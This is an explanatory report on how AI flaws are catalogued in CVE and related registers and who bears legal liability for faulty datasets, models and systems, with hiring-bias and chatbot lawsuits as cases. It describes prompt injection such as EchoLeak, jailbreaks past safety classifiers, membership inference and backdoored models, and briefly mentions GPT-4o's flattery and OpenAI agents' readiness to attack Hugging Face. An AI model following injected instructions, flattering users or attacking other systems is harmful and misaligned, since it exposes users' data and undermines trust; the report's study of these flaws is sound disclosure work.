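| Configuration | One installed copy | A Linux computer whose main program folder anyone can change | An AI agent with permission to delete files it only needs to read |
| Implementation | A program as its maker distributes it | A particular version of the Apache web server | The buffer overflow in TensorFlow |
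| Protocol | A specification that many programs follow | Bluetooth | A shared standard for connecting models to tools |
| Algorithm | A method that many programs or protocols use | MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files | Training by gradient descent |

These levels measure how general the vulnerable thing is, so they don't match the dataset, model and system levels. Data has no row of its own. A trained model is probably closest to an implementation, because its developer distributes it as a file and can give it a version number.

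CVE numbers mostly go to implementations. A badly configured computer usually gets none, since only its owner has to change anything. If many products use a specification or function that can't be used securely, it gets one number. If it can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation known to the authority assigning the numbers gets its own, because its maker could have avoided the problem. Under the current rules, the authority should also assign separate numbers if it can't tell whether secure use is possible.

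It isn't obvious which case gradient descent falls into. If an attacker who can interact with a network can always fool it, as CERT/CC maintains, then gradient descent can't be used securely on input from strangers and should get one number. But a factory might train a network to sort its own screws, using a camera that outsiders can't reach. If that counts as secure use, or if the authority isn't sure, each vulnerable product needs a separate number.

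Neither a single number nor thousands of separate ones would help much. A single number would apply to nearly every neural network in use, so a scanner that reported it would show the owner only that the product contains a neural network. Separate numbers would repeat the same warning thousands of times.

CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for assigning a CVE identifier to a method. It covers the weakness of MD5, which lets an attacker make two different files with the same fingerprint. Programmers could respond by switching to another fingerprinting method, but developers have no comparable replacement for gradient descent. Spring and colleagues add that assigning an identifier to a protocol makes clear that its designers have to fix it. Nobody has that responsibility for gradient descent.

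### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

The chip company NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that model flaws should almost never be given CVE numbers. Its security staff sort proposed CVEs for models into three groups: flaws in the software that loads or serves the model; supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights; and statistical behaviours, such as bias or the memorisation of training data, which NVIDIA thinks application designers should deal with.

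NVIDIA asks two questions to decide whether a model should get a vulnerability number. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

NVIDIA treats a model that misreads an altered road sign as working normally, because it is applying its parameters as trained. This test is of limited use because every model passes it, even a backdoored model responding to its trigger. Yet NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored models, which it says may deserve a vulnerability number.

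The second question explains the exception better. A poisoned weights file is a specific file that users can check for and replace. But if users are told that their classifier is open to adversarial examples, they can only take the same precautions they would need for any other classifier.

But the CVE Program doesn't require a problem to be unique, since it gives a shared specification its own number when nobody can use it securely. NVIDIA describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the programme's rules, authorities should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. If an authority can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the issue. NVIDIA's view of what the register should contain is reasonable, but it is stricter than the programme's rules.

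NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed on the query. The comparison works well for an application that lets anyone send a model unlimited questions. It works less well for attacks that hide instructions in ordinary text, because programmers can reliably keep commands and data apart in a database query, but nobody has an equally reliable way to do this for language models.

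NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells the chips many models run on and publishes models itself, and a public list of numbered flaws could make customers wary of models. This isn't a decisive reason to doubt the argument, since NVIDIA also makes frameworks and wants the numbers assigned to those.

Two older cases fit NVIDIA's distinction. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter with one in Cylance's malware detector. Proofpoint's flaw let an attacker copy the filter's model using the scores it gave to many messages, and it was registered as CVE-2019-20634. The remedy was to reveal less information, which didn't require a new model. Cylance's flaw let malware get past the detector, and it got a CERT/CC note but no CVE number. Two cases can't establish a policy, though. Both records would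 also have helped a customer decide how far to trust the product.

Spring and colleagues argue for numbering flaws in machine learning mainly because it would help communication. Researchers have known about algorithm flaws for years but have no clear way to reach the people who run AI products. A shared identifier would let both groups refer to the same flaw, even if nobody could fix it yet. Alhajjar and colleagues found in their RAND report that many AI vulnerabilities are only partly patchable, and they recommend clear criteria for cataloguing them and fitting them into existing systems. That doesn't have to mean a CVE number for each model, because the report's 31 classes of vulnerability are more like categories, which have a separate list.

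### Prompt injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general kinds of mistakes, while a CVE record describes one occurrence of such a mistake in a product. The entry for prompt injection, in which a language model takes outside text as instructions, is CWE-1427.

CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* locates the weakness in how a product builds its prompts, which causes the model to confuse users' text with the developer's directions. The entry also attributes part of the problem to the model, which often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. It lists training among the stages at which the weakness can enter, along with design, configuration and the integration of the model into other software. So a fault in this category can lie at the model level, the system level or both.

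CVE records are less flexible because each has to name a product. A well-known example is CVE-2025-32711, which its discoverers called EchoLeak. Microsoft registered it in 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, because it could expose a customer's data. The underlying weakness is that a language model can mistake outside text for instructions. Many models share it, but the record covers only Copilot.

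Registering the vulnerability against Copilot was sensible because Microsoft controls what Copilot reads and what it can do with the information, so the company could act without waiting for a better model. Customers also know whether they use Copilot, but they may not know which models it runs on. The shared-function rule gives the same result, with a separate number for each vulnerable application, if some applications can use a language model securely, for instance by keeping private data away from outside text.

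The record doesn't establish that Copilot was the only cause of the leak. A model that never followed instructions in outside text would presumably have prevented it too, so under a but-for test the model could count as a cause as well as Copilot.

By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program whose name refers to the AI company DeepSeek. The record lists the program's developer as the vendor, and users can fix the flaw by upgrading from version 2.52.0 to 2.53.0. Another concerns REMS, an OpsTree Solutions product that could be made to reveal its system prompt. Neither record lists a language model as the affected product.

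The 29 records don't include all registered prompt injections. Under CWE's guidance, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) may belong under a different weakness, as may cases in which a product builds its prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted. People who register flaws also don't always choose the same category.

### What OpenAI leaves out

A company that assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products has a lot of say over what gets registered. The policy OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November covers technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI asks people to report these through separate safety channels. Under this policy, neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the readiness of OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face would have received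 a number, although a flaw the agents exploited in software that someone distributes could have.

Excluding jailbreaks is roughly consistent with the CVE rules. Under those rules, authorities shouldn't count getting past a detection method known to be imperfect as a vulnerability. They can make an exception if the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Getting a forbidden answer past Anthropic's classifiers with clever wording would probably not count. The fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged an answer looks more like the exception, at least if it had been in a public product and had a security impact.

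OpenAI's policy on flaws in its own servers is more questionable. It generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to server-side issues. A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would therefore usually get no number, whereas Microsoft gave EchoLeak one even though it repaired Copilot on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. The argument for OpenAI's policy is that customers can't do anything with the number, but they may still want to know whether their data leaked before the repair, and it would help to have a number to cite when they ask.

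Under the CVE Program's rules, neither AI nor cloud technology can be the only reason for deciding whether to assign a CVE number. The program also has a tag for flaws that affect only hosted services, so it clearly expects to register some of them. OpenAI has room to comply because it qualifies its policy with the word "generally". Because OpenAI also announces some refusals in advance, a higher body in the program would have to assess a flaw refused in this way once it became public.

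Hosted models make record-keeping difficult. Cattell and colleagues observe that users often can't tell which version they are using, and can't reproduce a problem after the company has fixed it. It would help that a CVE record can identify a product by dates instead of versions. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, was available for only a few days in April 2025.

### How many AI flaws have numbers?

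Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 2,000 of them (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The other 670 or so (0.52% of all records) involved attacks on AI itself.

Small errors in the sorting could change these figures a lot. If the agents wrongly marked 1% of the other 126,000 records as relevant to AI, that would add about 1,260 false cases, well over half the total. In a 2024 paper, Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. Maugeri found more reports involving attacks on AI from 2024 onwards, which explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the papers' different definitions of what to count.

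Traditional flaws may make up a large share of registered flaws because the real vulnerabilities are in the surrounding software, as NVIDIA holds, or because model flaws are common but numbering authorities turn them away. A count of registered flaws can't distinguish between these explanations.

The CVE Program has been working on clearer guidance. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by a security company, the programme formed an AI Working Group in August 2024. The group's early view was that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally shouldn't get a CVE number, while one that exposes personal data or hidden functions can. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January that the group was drafting a statement of the programme's position. By October, the board was discussing a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, and hadn't decided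 whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

The playbook doesn't seem to have appeared since. The August 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability and when to number it mention AI only to stop authorities from treating AI alone as grounds for a decision. Authorities must still use their own judgment on models and datasets.

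### Where the other reports can go

AVID has paused new vulnerability entries until the field agrees on a definition, though it once seemed a natural place to register flaws that CVE excludes. In its 2026 rebuild, AVID added 277 reports rather than vulnerability entries. Some come from automated tests of language models, but others cover flaws that already had CVE numbers. AVID's own examples of system-level failures include ordinary software faults, such as a missing permission check in a tool called Lunary.

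AVID also narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. It now covers generative models with published weights, closed models and assistants, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. This does not include datasets or specialised models such as the retinal classifiers from the experiment on random starts. The entry on BERT's gender bias remains in the database as a legacy record. The pause accurately reflects the state of the terminology, but it leaves people without a shared, lasting entry for a flaw that several reports describe.

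For now, the best place for a report depends on what someone has found.

| Finding | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| A security flaw in an AI product | The product's maker, then a higher body in the CVE Program if the flaw is public and the maker won't number it |
| A jailbreak or harmful answer from a company's model | The company's safety channel, and AVID if the model is general-purpose |
| A security weakness that many models share | CERT/CC, whose notes can cover flaws outside CVE's scope, or CWE, which has used outside proposals |
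| Harm that has already happened | The AI Incident Database |

Few of these reports reach the scanners that companies use to check their software. A bank that downloads a model with a known bias, for example, will probably learn of the bias only if someone there thinks to search for reports of it.

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process called coordinated flaw disclosure. The developer would publish an extended model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and limits. Someone who found behaviour outside the stated purpose would report it, and an automated check would try to reproduce it. An independent panel would settle disputes. Accepted flaws would go into a public list modelled on CVE.

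They also explain why a single wrong answer shouldn't usually count. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so the developer learns little from one missed message, but an easy method for getting any message through is worth reporting. For bias, the reporter needs enough cases to show a pattern, and the panel has to judge whether those cases are a fair sample.

The weak point is the model card, because the developer writes it. A flaw has to be unexpected and outside the model's scope, and that scope includes known limitations. BERT's page already warns of biased predictions, so a developer could argue that the bias is expected and within scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the scope grow to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee. The panel would still need the power to decide that a warning isn't enough, or developers could avoid having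 flaws registered by describing them in advance.

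## Who is legally responsible for a faulty component and for the finished system?

Registering a flaw can warn other users, but it doesn't help someone the flaw has already harmed. That person has to find a company that is legally responsible, which isn't always the one that supplied the faulty part.

Suppose a hotel chain operating in the European Union and California uses a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A software firm made the tool by fine-tuning another company's general-purpose language model on 200,000 old hiring records bought from a data seller. A 56-year-old receptionist with thirty years' experience applies for a job, scores 41 and is rejected within the hour. The tool lowered her score because of her age, which could have happened in four ways.

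The old records may come from recruiters who usually rejected older applicants. The original model may have rated older applicants lower before anyone fine-tuned it. The software firm may have had sound records and a sound model but trained the tool to predict who would still be working for the employer in ten years, which counts against anyone close to retirement. Or the hotel chain may have switched on a setting that deducts points for more than twenty years' experience.

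In the three-level scheme, the biased records are a dataset fault and the chain's setting is a system fault. The other two are model faults, but different companies caused them, so knowing a fault's level isn't always enough to identify the company that caused it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Each company's duties depend on its role. Authorities enforce these duties, but the Act gives people like the receptionist no right to compensation.

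According to *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reprints the official text and definitions, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk, which brings especially strict duties.

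| Company | Role | Main duties in this case | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it, summarise its training data publicly, and have a copyright policy | 2 August 2025 |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, test the tool, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
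| Hotel chain | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, check any input data it controls, keep logs, and tell applicants about the tool | 2 December 2027 |
| Data seller | No role of its own | At most, agree in writing what information to give the software firm | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission says that providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

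The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. A tool already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

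Article 10 of the Act requires the software firm to know where its data came from and how it was prepared, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps against any it finds. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the tool's purpose. The hiring records could be free of errors in the sense that every rejection in them really happened, and the tool could still learn from them to reject older people. The firm would therefore have to check the pattern of past decisions as well as the accuracy of each entry.

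The software firm has this duty even though it bought the records from somebody else. It is less clear how far the duty extends to the original model's training text, which the firm didn't choose and probably can't inspect. The firm could at least test the finished tool for age bias, whatever its source.

### When a company takes over another's role

The table applies only if each company keeps to its role. Under the current official text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, which sets rules for the AI value chain, the hotel chain would become the provider of the hiring tool if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it. Deducting points for experience probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification if the software firm offers this as an ordinary setting, because the firm planned for it.

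A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the hotel chain had used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of the hiring tool, it could have made the chatbot a high-risk system and taken on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The article covers suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but doesn't mention data. A purchased dataset is plausibly a component, though its seller could dispute that. Whether the records were collected lawfully is a separate question.

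The software firm has also changed the developer's model, so it might count as the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked*. The Commission assumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

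A common approximation puts the computation for training at six operations per weight per token. Suppose the original model has 10 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 3 × 10²³. If each of the 200,000 hiring records is 2,500 tokens long, the firm fine-tunes on 500 million tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × (5 × 10⁸) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

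This is a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Freshfields explains that if the firm didn't know and couldn't estimate how much computation the original model had taken, the threshold would be a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The firm's computation would still be far below either figure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, they generally have to document only their own changes. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes an exception for models with systemic risk, whose modifiers take on all the systemic-risk duties.

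The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. In the insecure-code experiments, modest fine-tuning made models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. But the Commission's threshold only determines who has the duties of a model provider. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool however little computation it used, so it can't use the threshold to avoid Article 10.

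### Compensation for a defective product in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for defective products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and claimants sue under that law. The rules should be much the same everywhere, although countries may differ on whether a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

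The receptionist probably couldn't use the directive to claim for a lost job. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Its explanatory recitals list discrimination among the harms that don't create liability by themselves. She would more naturally bring a claim against the hotel chain under the EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment. Once she establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, the chain has to prove there was none. Since the chain made the hiring decision, it probably couldn't avoid that claim by blaming the software firm.

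She could try a product claim, though, if a doctor diagnosed her with depression after the tool had rejected her at forty of the chain's hotels. The directive defines a defect in terms of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that an unfair score doesn't make a tool unsafe. If the court did find the tool defective, the result would depend on which of the four possible faults was to blame.

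The directive expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes, so the software firm would be liable for a defective hiring tool even without proof that it had been careless. The firm is also liable for defective components it built into the tool. If the original model was biased, the receptionist could sue the software firm for the whole product, the model developer for the component, or both. A court could order either company to pay the full amount, and the two could then argue over how to share it.

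A component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the finished product defective. It also has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. If the age bias came from the firm's decision to predict who would stay for ten years, the model developer could use this defence, perhaps by showing that the original model gave older applicants fair scores.

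The data seller's liability is less certain. The directive's list of products doesn't include data, and its recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". But the records might still count as a component, because a component can be intangible and the software firm built its tool with them. The receptionist may not need to settle this, since she can sue the software firm over the finished tool.

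If the fault was the chain's setting, she could use the directive against the chain only if it counted as a manufacturer, and a company that only uses a product normally doesn't count as one. The software firm could argue that its tool was sound until the chain misused it. She could answer that the firm supplied the setting and should have foreseen how employers would use it. If the court agreed that the tool itself was defective, the chain's contribution wouldn't reduce what the firm owed her.

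A model developer that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, but the software firm would remain liable for a free model that it had put into a commercial product.

### Presumptions that help a claimant

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

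The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If the technology is so complicated that proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosed evidence, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

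A breach of Article 10 of the AI Act might trigger the presumption about safety rules, if a court accepts that Article 10 is meant to prevent psychological injury. But the software firm has no Article 10 duty until December 2027. For almost a year before then, a claimant will be able to sue under the new product rules but not rely on that breach.

### Character.AI as a product and Google as a component maker

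The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so its courts have been applying older rules on products and discrimination. In both of the best-known cases, the main rulings came on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on language models. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of her claims go ahead.

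The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ruled out product liability. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas and expressions in it. Garcia complained about what the characters said and about design choices, such as not checking users' ages, giving them no way to exclude indecent content, and programming the characters with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects. This but-for argument resembles the ones engineers use. A different model might also have prevented the conversations, but Garcia didn't have to rule that out at this stage.

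Under Florida law, a component maker can be held liable in two cases: the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and intellectual property to Character.AI, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud computing.

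The judge found this enough to let the claim continue. But she said Google wouldn't count as a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. As a contrast, she cited a case in which a court decided that a company that had helped a carmaker design its seats hadn't played a substantial part in integrating them into the car. A developer that sells every customer the same general-purpose model looks more like the maker of a standard part than Google did in Garcia's account, but it could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

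Google disputed that account, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle. No court found that the app was defective or that Google had made part of it, and the 2025 order doesn't bind other courts.

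### Workday as the employers' agent

The second case is closer to the receptionist's. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday, whose tools screen applicants for many employers. By his account, all of them were rejected, including one he submitted at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected less than an hour later.

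Workday argued that US employment law didn't cover it because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and she decided that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program performs it. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, since the plaintiff, Mobley, hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

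During the hearing, the judge described a hypothetical vendor that secretly makes its tool reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this. The judge concluded that nobody, it seemed, would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent.

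The judge's reasoning depended on the allegation that Workday's software helps decide who advances and doesn't just apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way". In the hotel chain's case, the software firm's liability could therefore depend on which of the four faults caused the low score. If the cause was the records, the original model or the fine-tuning, the firm's tool took part in the decision, and the firm could be liable as the chain's agent. If the tool only deducted points because the chain had set it to, the firm would have a better defence. The same reasoning doesn't make the model developer an agent, because the chain didn't hand any of its hiring over to the developer.

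The case has since focused on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Workday denies the remaining claims, saying its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications.

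In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed applicants over forty to join a collective claim against Workday. In March 2026, it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had accepted that argument in other cases, according to HR Dive, so a higher court could still reverse the decision. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the March ruling changed little. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

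In June 2026, a California federal court let claims against Workday under California law continue (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In September, the plaintiffs asked for class status on claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday asked the court to stop workers from suing as a group, arguing that they couldn't show that its tools had affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

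### Does a claimant have to prove where the fault lies?

In a disparate-impact case, the claimant can begin with results. Suppose the hotel chain interviews 30% of applicants under forty (300 of 1,000) but only 18% of older applicants (90 of 500). If age made no difference to anyone's chances, a gap this large would occur by luck less than once in a million times. The receptionist could show this without examining the model, although the chain might reply that older people had applied for more competitive jobs.

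Judge Lin took a similar view when she allowed the collective claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could show how Workday's system affected people over forty, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. In his complaint, Mobley blames both the design of the tools and biased training data, and he didn't have to choose between them to get past the motion to dismiss.

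Under the law on race and sex discrimination, a claimant comes closer to having to identify the level of a failure, because she must normally identify the particular practice that caused the difference. If she shows that the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court can treat the whole process as one practice. This exception might cover a fine-tuned model, since the original training and the fine-tuning shaped the same weights. However, a vendor could object that anyone with both the original and fine-tuned models can run them on the same applications and compare the scores.

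Where the fault originated can also affect the defence. In an age discrimination case, a company can avoid liability for disparate impact by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The software firm might argue that it was reasonable to predict who would stay for ten years, but a court might reject this because that prediction is so closely tied to age. The firm would have a much weaker argument if its tool had copied the habits of recruiters who rejected older people.

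*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a claim before a court decides whether the employer used AI. Criminal law can single out another party, as when prosecutors charged the operator after the Tempe crash but not Uber.

A claimant can therefore usually sue the employer or the maker of the finished product without proving whether the failure was in the dataset, the model or the system. She is more likely to need that proof against a supplier further up the chain, such as the model developer. The companies will also need it if one of them pays her and tries to recover the money from another.

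### Who holds the evidence?

Each company in the hiring case has a different part of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, scores and settings | Hotel chain | Whether older applicants did worse, and whether the chain deducted points for experience |
| Fine-tuned model, training objective and bias tests | Software firm | Whether the fine-tuning introduced or increased the bias |
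| Sources of the hiring records | Data seller | Who made the original decisions, and how |
| Original model and its training data | Model developer | Whether the bias was there before fine-tuning |

The Workday plaintiffs have had trouble getting the first two kinds. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). According to PYMNTS, Workday did have to hand over the historical data underlying its audits, so the protection may cover the lawyers' selection and the results but not the raw records.

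The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its own content. But some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged both sides to find a solution.

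Some of the delay came from the plaintiffs' side. In another order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found strong signs that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but still hadn't subpoenaed any of them.

Maatman and his co-authors work for Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, and they recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. This advice is sensible for a defendant, but it may make the tests most likely to locate a fault the hardest for a claimant to see. A European court hearing a product claim could order disclosure and presume a defect if the company refused, though national rules on lawyers' confidentiality might still protect some of the tests.

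The receptionist could test the tool herself by sending the hotel chain pairs of invented applications that differ only in their dates. If the younger version regularly scored higher, she would have good evidence that the tool penalises age, but none about which company caused it. To trace the cause, a court's expert would need access to the software firm's tool, with the chain's settings switched off, and to the developer's original model. If the original model treated both versions alike and the tool didn't, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. The expert would then have to retrain the model with corrected records or a different objective to separate the data seller's part in the bias from the software firm's.

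Any such investigation has to begin early. The AI Act will require the hotel chain to keep the tool's logs for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives a claimant three years to sue once she knows about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she waits two years, the chain may have deleted the record of the settings it was using when the tool scored her application.

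## Does unlawful training data make the model unlawful?

The software firm in the hiring example bought its 200,000 old hiring records from a data seller. Suppose the seller stole them from recruiters' computers, but the tool trained on them treats applicants of every age fairly. Tests would find nothing wrong with the tool. The firm may still have to stop using it, depending on whether the theft is legally a problem with the records alone or also with the weights.

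In an article on an early American case, the law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company in this position should delete only the data, or also models that don't contain the data. One argument for deleting the models is that the company got them through a wrongful act and shouldn't profit from it. Another is that if the weights still hold somebody's personal data or song lyrics, everyone who copies the model copies those too. Only the first argument applies to a model that has retained none of the data. Regulators and courts have used both.

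### When a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified. Anyone who uses such information needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, must be able to show that it complied.

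In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose role is to keep national authorities consistent, how the GDPR applies to AI models. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB's answer that December, starts with whether a model is anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information.

Some models are never anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. In others, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody intended it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. An authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

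The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. If a tester could recover the records of 20 of the 200,000 job applicants, the average risk would be one in ten thousand, but the model wouldn't be anonymous, because those 20 people would be exposed.

The hiring tool outputs only a score from 0 to 100, but it could still reveal information about the people in its training data. Models often fit their training examples slightly better than similar new ones. In a membership inference attack, somebody uses that difference to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For this tool, a successful attack would reveal that the person had once applied for a job. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider what someone with direct access to the weights could do, so a filter on the tool's output wouldn't settle whether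 the model could reveal personal data. A published model has to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can access.

Passing a test shows only that a model resists the attacks in the test. Differential privacy, which the EDPB lists among the measures an authority should look for, can provide a more general guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible trained models,

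P(Train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely than leaving it out. This limits how much any attack can reveal about whether the record was included, even an attack not yet invented. The EDPB doesn't say how small ε should be or put a number on "insignificant", so authorities must decide case by case. If they can't confirm from the controller's documents that its measures worked, they can find that it has failed to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted a record.

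### Three scenarios for unlawfully processed data

The EDPB then considers what happens if the developer had no legal basis for training on the data. The table applies the EDPB's three scenarios to the hiring tool.

| Scenario | What the software firm must check | What the hotel chain must check | Does the earlier breach affect later use? |
|---|---|---|---|
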